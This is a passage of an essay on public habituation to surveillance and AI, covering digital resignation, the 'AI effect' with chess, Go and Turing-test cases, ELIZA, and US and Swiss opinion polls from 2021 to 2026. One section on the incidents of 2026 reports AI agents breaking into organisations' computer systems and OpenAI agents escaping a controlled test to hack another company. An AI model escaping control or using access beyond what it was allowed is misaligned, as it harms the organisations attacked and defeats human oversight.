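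Most people seem to have carried on as before. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which tracked web searches, browsing and privacy tool use from May 2013 to January 2014, concludes that the public's habits hardly changed despite continuing news coverage. This is compatible with Penney's result, since a few people can avoid a few subjects without changing the overall figures. Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, found that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes nearly two years later, and that a quarter of those, or about 22% of all adults, said they had changed how they used technology in some way.

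### Acceptance and resignation

People say they value privacy but use services that collect data about them, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Concern about AI has similarly risen along with its use. One reading is that people have accepted surveillance. They may still tell interviewers they are concerned, but they have judged the services worth the data and no longer find its collection unusual.

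The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow proposed another interpretation in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). In their account, people who want to control what companies know about them keep using the services because they feel that nothing they do will make a difference. Draper and Turow call this feeling digital resignation and argue that companies encourage it, for example by writing their policies in jargon and by calling them "privacy policies" when they mostly describe how the company uses people's data.

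Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy had already measured resignation in a 2015 survey of Americans. They asked people whether they agreed with two statements, one saying that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and the other that they had come to accept having little control. Someone who has stopped caring about privacy should agree only with the second statement, while a resigned person should agree with both. Fifty-eight per cent agreed with both.

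Later polls don't show the drop in concern that we would expect if people were coming to accept data collection. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used the data it collected about them, up from 64% in 2019. In the same survey, 73% felt they had little or no control over what companies did with their data, and 79% felt the same about the government. Two polls can't show a long-term trend, but Americans probably didn't become more comfortable with the government's use of their data over those four years.

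Resignation doesn't explain all the inaction either. After the Snowden disclosures, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans thought it would be difficult to find tools that would give them more privacy, which fits resignation. But 53% had neither adopted nor considered a search engine that doesn't track their searches, and another 13% didn't know such search engines existed. Most people hadn't given up on this option, because they had never considered it. Carnegie Mellon's Facebook members, who had privacy controls close at hand, hid most of the items in the table from strangers within four years, so at least some people act on their concern when it is easy.

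Courts can mistake resignation for acceptance. Suppose a woman is sure that her phone company sells records of her movements, and she thinks this is outrageous. Asked whether she expects those records to stay private, she says no, because her idea of what is usual has changed even though her idea of what is proper hasn't. A judge who took her answer as evidence of what society considers reasonable would be treating her pessimism as consent.

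Kugler and Strahilevitz's surveys suggest people distinguish between these two ideas of normal. Some participants read about an arrest for possessing cocaine and others about an arrest for attempted murder. The crime affected how much privacy people thought the suspect would expect, but not whether they thought the police needed a warrant. The researchers suggest that some people took the expectations question to be about what the police would bother to do, and the warrant question to be about what the law allowed. A survey that asks only what people expect could therefore show people expecting less privacy even if nobody had changed their mind about what the police should be allowed to do.

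## History and experiments on the AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to decide that a task never took much intelligence once machines can do it. Someone who is no longer impressed by a chess computer may have made that judgment about chess, or may just have got used to chess computers. The privacy surveys were similarly ambiguous, because Americans could expect less privacy without wanting the police to have more powers.

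### Where the idea came from

*The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, recalling that whenever someone got a computer to play good draughts or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

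These remarks imply different delays before people stop calling a machine intelligent. McCorduck's critics object as soon as the machine succeeds, whereas the people Brooks describes change their minds when someone explains how the machine works, which could be the same day or years later. Tesler's remark leaves no delay, because by his definition a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. None of the remarks requires people to live with the machine for a while first, as renormalization does.

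It is unclear who coined the term "AI effect". Hernández-Orallo (2014) already treated it as established in *AI Evaluation*, and Krašovec takes his definition from a 2019 history of AI by Michael Haenlein and Andreas Kaplan. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin used the same term for something slightly different, a change in which traits people consider essential to being human.

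A change of vocabulary can also look like the AI effect. According to *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), people increasingly refer to successful systems by their task, such as "facial recognition", and drop the label "AI". They may do this only for convenience, without having formed any view about whether recognizing faces takes intelligence.

### Chess after 1997

Chess used to be one of the standard signs of intelligence, along with arithmetic, memory and proving theorems. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), researchers also argued that such a complex game would force them to discover general insights, and that the techniques for playing it would help with real-world problems.

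In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Critics replied that it had won by brute force, working through enormous numbers of moves without understanding the game. Hernández-Orallo later wrote that it was really the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that had defeated Kasparov. By 2011, according to *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, chess and other early signs of machine intelligence were no longer used because machines now outperformed people at them, and the general insights expected from them had not arrived.

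That account is an impression of what experts thought, not based on a survey. It also mixes two reasons for dropping chess. One is that machines had become better at it, which isn't evidence about whether chess takes intelligence. The other is that progress in chess had turned out not to help much with anything else, which is a finding about chess itself.

### Go after 2016

Go was hard for computers because it has too many possible moves to search by brute force. Krašovec reports that shortly before 2016, computer scientists expected that a machine would need at least another decade to beat a top player, and that many people thought Go required creative intuition. Then AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly by playing millions of games, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

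Krašovec collects what critics of AI wrote afterwards:

| Year | Critic | Reason for discounting AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Meredith Broussard | It has no consciousness |
| 2019 | Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri | The rules of Go are fixed, and the game is a closed environment |
| 2021 | Kate Crawford | It is "statistical analysis at scale" |
| 2023 | James Bridle | Go belongs to a "narrow domain of puzzles", unlike imagination and creativity |

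He concludes that people went from seeing Go as a game of intuition to seeing it as mere mathematics. He objects in particular to Crawford's argument, because one could equally say that Lee Sedol's brain was only firing neurons. If a physical description of the process rules out intelligence, it also rules out human intelligence.

His explanation is that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they can't easily imagine one without the other. A machine that plays brilliantly seems like it should be aware, but people are fairly sure it isn't. They resolve the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent.

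The weakness in Krašovec's case is that the people who thought Go needed intuition are not the ones who dismissed AlphaGo. Broussard may have thought in 2010 that intelligence requires consciousness, in which case she didn't change her standard. Krašovec's evidence that Go once stood for intuition also comes partly from a book published in 2019, three years after the match. To show that people changed their minds, he would need the same people's opinions from before and after the match, as in a panel survey.

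Santoro and Monin began discussing the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. Santoro told Simmons (2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*) that people seemed defensive at the time and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that people reacted within weeks rather than years.

### The imitation game after 2025

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. Turing argued that if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. He also wrote of a machine doing well in five-minute conversations, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

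In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a Turing test with 126 students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers told some of the language models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

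| System | Chosen as the human, by students | Chosen as the human, by online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |

A system indistinguishable from a person would score 50%. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times in four.

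In the same paper that announced the pass, Jones and Bergen wrote that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and doesn't measure intelligence directly. This objection is much older than the result, although the timing makes it look like an immediate example of the AI effect. They trace it to the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who worried in 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes Turing's game as largely a device in a philosophical argument, which the field had mistaken for a literal test. Hernández-Orallo had already made the same point. He called the publicity around a 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London "preposterous" and considered its results little better than earlier ones.

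Not everyone dismisses a test once machines get close to passing it. Temtsin (2025) expects the Turing test to remain central for years. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin had people play Turing's three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. Participants needed more than five minutes on average, so short time limits may explain why other studies found that models passed. The experiment used GPT-4, so it doesn't contradict Jones and Bergen's result with the newer GPT-4.5.

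The interrogators' methods may be better evidence of a changed standard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's style or the flow of the conversation. One of the most reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something that any AI should know. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the hardest thing for machines to imitate because computers excel at logic and arithmetic. But no one ran the same game in 1960, so we don't know whether interrogators would have asked different questions then.

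### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Santoro and Monin tested experimentally whether news of progress in AI changes people's idea of what makes them human. They started from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. If people had come to see AI as a rival group, they might emphasize the human traits it lacked.

They drew up 20 human traits and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten of them, which the researchers called shared:

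- calculation, logic, memory, following rules and predicting what will happen
- language, communication, face recognition, hearing and a sense of hot and cold

The gap was large for the other ten, the distinctive traits:

- culture, beliefs, humour, morality and spirituality
- desires, happiness, love, personality and relationships

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the others read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various traits are to being human. People who had read about AI rated distinctive traits, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than the others did.

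Santoro and Monin had also expected the first group to rate the shared traits as less essential, but the group didn't. As Santoro told Simmons, people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature" even if humans were no longer the best at it.

One further experiment tested whether the effect instead came from thinking of something non-human as if it were a person, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a third, participants read only a brief mention that AI was improving, and the effect still appeared. Santoro and Monin wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they had tested nearly 5,000 people in four experiments.

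Neither that account nor Simmons's article gives the size of the effect. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment will usually detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so the effect could be reliable but small. The experiments also measured people's opinions just after they had read something. Reading an article about AI could change opinions more than living through the same news does, as telling people about the *Riley* ruling did in the privacy surveys.

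McCorduck's version of the AI effect holds that people demote whatever machines can do. If so, participants should have rated logic and language as less essential to being human, but they did not. The experiment asked about being human, though, while the critics McCorduck described were talking about thinking. A participant could easily believe both that using logic is essential to being human and that a computer using logic isn't thinking. The experiments therefore show that people place more value on what machines lack, but leave open whether they place less value on what machines can do.

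Santoro and Monin collected these answers in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened or have become used to AI. The classification of the traits may also be out of date. Participants had considered personality and a sense of humour distinctively human, but GPT-4.5 passed for human with a persona that gave it a subdued personality and a dry sense of humour. If people now think AI can have a personality, the same experiment might push them towards fewer distinctive traits.

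Reading an AI system's own writing seems to affect people differently from reading about AI. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about the capacity to act and the capacity to feel before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated their own capacities higher but thought both were less unique to humans. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a trait can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. But Santoro and Monin's participants reacted to AI by stressing how humans differ from it, while Jacobs and colleagues' participants came to see less of a difference.

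The direction of the change may depend on what the machine can do. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people who saw machines with social and emotional abilities credited them with a more humanlike mind. They then judged actual people to be less human, and treated employees worse as a result. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human could have, and people saw more of a contrast between machines and humans. So a machine that seems emotional may lower people's standard for what counts as human, but one that seems alien may not.

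### When dropping a test is the right decision

People may stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence because they have learned that it was poor evidence. According to Hernández-Orallo, the AI pioneer John McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, but researchers mostly followed Marvin Minsky, who defined it as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers could then succeed by finding a way to do a task without intelligence, and often did. On this view, people stop calling the task an AI problem because someone has solved it "without full-fledged intelligence".

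A test that measures intelligence in people may not measure it in machines. A child who can multiply four-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other things too, because she uses the same memory and concentration for all of them. A pocket calculator multiplies better than she does but can't do those other things, so its skill at multiplication isn't evidence of general ability. People who stop treating multiplication as a sign of intelligence in machines have learned something, and they can still use it to assess children.

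Modern benchmarks have a similar problem. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) explains that researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to test, such as reading comprehension, but a machine can often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Machines had already beaten human scores on several such tests while still far from having the general abilities the tests were named after. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that test questions taken from the internet may be in a system's training data, so a high score can partly reflect memory.

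Standards can also become more lenient. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) gives the example of machine translation. Early researchers judged systems against perfect accuracy, partly because governments wanted translations for intelligence work, where an error could cause a political crisis. Later systems still fell short of that standard, but they were good enough to sell, and people called them a breakthrough. Lists of examples of the AI effect leave out cases like this one, in which people praised machines for meeting a lower standard.

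Suppose two critics, Nadia and Owen, both say that a program that plays a certain board game well must be intelligent. Nadia adds that such a program should also be able to learn a new game from its rulebook. A program then wins the world championship but can't learn any other game. Nadia withdraws her claim because the program failed a test she set beforehand, so she has learned that the game was a poor test of intelligence. Owen withdraws his because the program "only does calculations", but he could have said that about any computer program before the championship, so he has changed his standard.

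The example suggests four things to check when someone drops a test:

- whether they, or others who share their view, gave the reason before a machine succeeded
- whether the reason predicts something the machine will fail to do, and whether anyone has tried it
- whether they would accept the same reason for denying that a person is intelligent
- whether they say in advance what result would persuade them

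By these criteria, critics had good reasons to drop chess. Researchers had predicted that progress in chess would bring general insights, and it didn't. Critics also had fairly good reasons to drop the imitation game. Philosophers had objected to it for sixty years, and the results partly support their objections, since interrogators judged which witness was human more by slang and personality than by reasoning.

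Some objections in the Go case hold up better than others. Gray and Suri's point about fixed rules implies that AlphaGo would do badly in a less orderly setting, which people can test. The objection that AlphaGo has no consciousness doesn't identify anything it will fail to do, and Krašovec adds that a lack of awareness doesn't imply a lack of intelligence. The complaint about statistics fails the third check, for the reason Krašovec gives about neurons, unless the critic can name a further ability that statistics can't produce.

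Dropping one test after another may be unreasonable even if each decision is reasonable. A critic who always chooses the next test from the things machines still can't do will never have to call a machine intelligent, however capable it becomes. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues for an explicit, quantitative definition of intelligence, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* argues for testing systems on a wide range of problems instead of one benchmark. Both proposals would make it harder to choose the standard after seeing the result.

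### Reading too much into simple programs

People also make the opposite error of seeing a mind in a simple program, which is known as the ELIZA effect. The name comes from a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to what people typed. Users became attached to ELIZA and credited it with understanding. This troubled Weizenbaum enough that he wrote a book against such illusions ten years later.

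Krašovec compares early users to the audience at a puppet show, who react to the puppets as if they were alive while knowing that they aren't. He argues that the ELIZA effect was common when AI was weak and that denial took over as AI improved, so people now give machines less credit the more they can do. As an example, he cites the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was widely ridiculed for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

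But the ELIZA effect hasn't disappeared. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports that users have come to believe that language models have mental states, including emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion. These beliefs are distinct from beliefs about how well the models reason, so a user could make both errors at once, insisting that a chatbot doesn't really think while feeling that it cares about her.

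Other evidence suggests that most people see little feeling in these systems. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a survey in which 975 people rated 26 things, including AI systems, animals and objects. On average, they rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to hold machines responsible, and judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Some people may still think ChatGPT has feelings despite the low average, and rating it alongside animals may have reminded people how different it is.

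When Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a baseline, interrogators chose it as the human 23% of the time. Many of those who chose it said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They expected a machine to be polite, helpful and well informed, and ELIZA was none of these. Sixty years earlier, any program that answered could seem human, but by 2025 people's idea of a normal machine had changed so much that ELIZA's faults could make it seem human.

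### How long dismissal takes

None of these studies measured the time between a machine's achievement and people's dismissal of it. The cases give only rough limits:

| Case | Achievement | Dismissal on record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Out of use as a sign of intelligence by 2011 | At most 14 years |
| Go | 2016 | First of the critics Krašovec quotes, 2018 | At most 2 years |
| Imitation game | 2025 | Gunderson's objection, 1964 | 61 years before |

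The table is not good evidence that dismissal is speeding up. The chess date is when someone wrote that the change had already happened, and critics had called Deep Blue a brute-force machine long before 2011. Broussard must have written her 2018 book some time before it appeared. For the imitation game, the objection came before the success, which contradicts Krašovec's claim that denial always follows success.

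The dates also come from the quickest or most prominent critics, usually academics and writers with a professional interest in AI. These dates don't show when ordinary newspaper readers stopped being impressed by chess computers, or whether they had ever thought chess was a good test of intelligence. Writers on the AI effect also choose cases in which dismissal happened. If a machine composes a good symphony and most people still think that doing so takes intelligence, nobody cites it as an example of the effect.

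Measuring the delay would take a panel survey that began before the achievement. Suppose that 80% of a panel say that proving a hard mathematical theorem takes intelligence, whoever or whatever does it. After a machine proves one, the share falls to 60% within three years and eventually settles at 40%. The half-life would be three years. Because the share might be falling for other reasons, researchers would also have to ask about a comparable task that machines still can't do. They would also have to ask people why they had changed their minds. Some would give reasons like Nadia's and others like Owen's, and only the second group would have changed their standard.

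## Opinion polls on AI, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center first asked Americans how they felt about AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and has asked again every year since. Respondents say whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Because the series starts before chatbots reached the public, it shows the initial reaction and whether it lasted.

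### Concern rose once and stayed high

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also gives the results by age:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Dec 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
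| Aug 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped by 14 points in under eight months, beginning a few weeks after ChatGPT launched, and then hardly changed for three years. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 may be noise. Pew's 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but the surveys before and after the jump used the same wording.

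The plateau after the jump can't show how quickly Americans get used to any particular use of AI, because AI kept changing. If AI had stayed as it was in 2023 and the extra concern had halved every two years, only about five of the 14 extra points would have been left by June 2026, for a total of about 43%. If new uses of AI had also added about four points of concern a year, the total would have stayed at 52%.

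Pew's wording adds to the difficulty because the question is about *increased* use. Someone who disliked AI-written emails in 2023 and no longer minds them in 2026 can honestly say that a further increase worries her. In Frederick and Loewenstein's terms, her standard has shifted but her response isn't dulled. The plateau is some evidence against dulling, since people who had become indifferent to AI in general should worry less about more of it. That would not hold if the prospect became more alarming each year.

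Age groups also moved in opposite directions while the total stayed flat. Among people under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, reversing 12 of the 16 points the group had gained since December 2022. Half of that rise had disappeared after about two years. This is the closest the Pew series comes to a half-life for concern about AI, but only one of the four age groups showed a large fall. Over three years, about a fifth of that group also turned 65 and was replaced by younger, less concerned people, which could account for two or three of the 12 points.

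Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could in principle follow individuals, but the published figures are totals for each survey. A constant total could mean that few people changed their minds, or that many did and their changes cancelled out.

### More use without less concern

Over the same years, many more Americans started using AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, with readings of 23% and 34% in between.

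Pew also changed its question about chatbot use. Until 2025, it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked whether they ever use one. The older wording counted people who had tried ChatGPT once and stopped, so the change probably makes the growth in use look smaller than it was.

Surveys by the research organisation NORC also show growth in AI use. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

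The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports two Quinnipiac University polls, from April 2025 and March 2026. Between the polls, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, but the share who trusted its information most of the time or almost always stayed at about 21%. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

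One comparison suggests that familiarity calms people. In a Chapman University survey of 1,221 Americans in April 2026, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to a Greek news report, Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. But people who were already less afraid may have been more willing to try AI. Differences by age suggest the opposite, since adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet concern has risen fastest among the youngest.

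People may also use AI without approving of it. In a Pew survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work, where the choice may not be entirely theirs. Some may be resigned to AI, as many Americans are to the collection of their data.

### A Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about particular decisions instead of AI in general. They asked the same questions of 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, and 45% of respondents in the second had tried it.

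Respondents first read a definition of AI, with examples such as Siri and facial recognition. They then considered seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide and chose how much control humans should have.

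| Average over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Baumann and colleagues report significant falls in acceptance in four of the seven cases in the caption of their first chart, but in five in their results section. People became less willing to let AI make decisions that had nothing to do with chatbots, such as setting insurance premiums. This is the opposite of renormalization, at least over 17 months.

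The study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because the whole country experienced the same events, leaving no comparison group. News coverage of AI in Switzerland tripled over the period, and people may have been reacting to the coverage more than to AI tools they had used. Less educated people became more critical, while university graduates' acceptance stayed about the same. Acceptance fell significantly among women in five of the seven cases, but among men only for loans.

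The American series also jumped between 2022 and 2023, so the second Swiss survey may have been taken near the peak of people's reaction. A third survey with the same questions would show whether the opposition lasted.

### Signs of growing acceptance

Self-driving cars should be a good test of growing acceptance, because passengers and pedestrians can see how well the cars drive. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares surveys from 2023 and 2026 in which people judged whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who thought AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points. The share who answered "about as well" rose by most of that amount, and the share who thought AI drives better hardly changed.

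That is a little over two points a year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years for a further 30% of Americans to stop thinking that AI is the worse driver. The estimate is rough because it rests on two surveys, and it covers people's opinion of the cars' skill, not their fear of the cars or willingness to ride in one. Driverless cars may also have improved, in which case people have learned of the improvement and their standard may not have changed.

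Gallup's figure is national, so it doesn't show whether people who live in cities with driverless taxis changed their minds faster than others. The taxis reached different cities at different times, so researchers could compare opinion in each city before and after they arrived, as Dallman and Totty did with broadband.

The share of people who think AI is worse than humans also fell for financial advice (by six points) and medical advice (by five), but was essentially unchanged for hiring recommendations. Few people see how software ranks job applicants, so most have had little chance to revise their opinion, though Gallup's data can't establish that this is the reason.

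Gallup also found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. A half-life of about five years, fitted to the first two figures, would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

The decline came entirely from people aged 30 and over. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen by about 13 points between 2023 and 2025, then risen by about seven by 2026. In Pew's series, overall concern was flat over the same period. Gallup asked what AI does to society, while Pew asked how people feel about having more of it, so someone could decide that AI had done less damage than expected and still not want more.

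### Whether people recognise AI in products

People can't get used to or object to uses of AI they never notice. Surveys of AI use count only what people recognise as AI, so differences between their results are informative.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 (*AI Topline*), 22% said they had used or interacted with AI almost every day in the past month, and 16% said never. Around the same time, half of American adults told Pew that they didn't use chatbots. Annenberg's broader wording, "use or interact with", includes people who encounter AI without opening a chatbot.

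Even 16% looks high if AI is defined broadly. The Swiss researchers told respondents that AI includes systems that recommend products on Amazon and moderate posts on social media. By that definition, few people who go online could avoid AI for a month. Either these Americans didn't notice such systems or they don't call them AI.

Pew's survey measured this more directly by asking adults whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Of those asked, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. Those who weren't sure, and some who said no, may have been reading AI-written text without knowing it. The question doesn't measure how often people mistake an AI summary for an ordinary search result.

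Pew also asked owners of thermostats, doorbells and robot vacuums whether the devices had AI features. It estimated from the answers that 18% of adults had a smart doorbell that uses AI and 11% had a smart thermostat that does. Owners who didn't know their device used AI would have lowered those figures. Nobody checked the answers against the models people own, which would have measured how often owners recognize AI in their devices.

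Across 32 countries, 54% of people said that AI products and services had changed their lives in the past three to five years, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*. The other 46% may have noticed no AI, or noticed it and found that it changed little. Those who noticed no AI have not had the chance to form a reference point for it, and any reaction they have may come all at once when somebody tells them about it, as it did for some Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures.

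### After the incidents of 2026

Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026. Starting in July, a series of disclosures revealed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Most notably, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, resigned over AI's danger to humanity, and leading companies called for a slowdown.

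Several pollsters asked about AI that autumn, and a few had asked the same or a similar question earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its question about harm in daily life. Reuters and Ipsos repeated two questions, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The two most similar polls on the pace of development are Pew's February survey and an Associated Press and NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

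| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk (Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters) | roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |

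These polls show no detectable change in concern. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points to its highest since the question was first asked in March, but each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. It also came in the month when the researcher resigned and the companies called for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news. Even a real increase therefore couldn't be clearly attributed to the break-ins.

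The last row is the least reliable, because the two organisations offered different answers. Pew let people say that they weren't sure, and 16% did. If they are excluded, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, well above the AP-NORC figure, and the same two polls would seem to show concern falling. A YouGov poll in May 2026 had put the share at 71% (YouGov, 2026). Differences in wording alone could therefore produce an apparent rise or fall of several points between polls by different organisations.

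Fear that AI could destroy humanity seems to have been stable for longer. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). That is almost the same as the 62% in October 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI and several months of alarming news, though the 2023 poll used different wording and wasn't limited to registered voters.

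The larger recent increases in expected harm came before the disclosures. Quinnipiac's measure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and Gallup's rose by eight points in the year to May 2026. By July, many people the break-ins might have alarmed were probably already concerned.

The polls may also have missed a brief reaction. The effect of the *Riley* ruling on Americans' expectations was visible a week later and had vanished within a year. Quinnipiac's two polls, six months apart, would have missed a rise in concern in late July that faded by September. To find out whether people react less to each new incident, a pollster would have to ask the same question within days of every disclosure, and none of these pollsters did.

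Some of the autumn questions were closer to the subject of the incidents. In October, 73% of Americans thought there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents doing harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and agents for 33%. Neither question has results from before July, so nobody can tell whether the news about agents changed the answers.

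### What a general question leaves out

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys with random samples, all of which had more negative than positive answers. The share of positive answers depended heavily on the options offered. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle answer, 9% were positive, while in Quinnipiac's, which didn't, 34% expected more good than harm.

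A general question also combines opinions about very different things. In the October poll for ABC News, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% said they would refuse a job with an AI supervisor, and 51% already used AI for research. The same person could give all four answers, and a single figure for concern does not distinguish between them.

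Swiss respondents' acceptance of AI depended heavily on the decision. Around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for identifying fake news, but only about 3% would accept it without human oversight for stopping a patient's therapy. A country could let AI identify fake news with little protest and leave decisions about stopping therapy to people, and its general level of concern might still match that of a country that had done the opposite.

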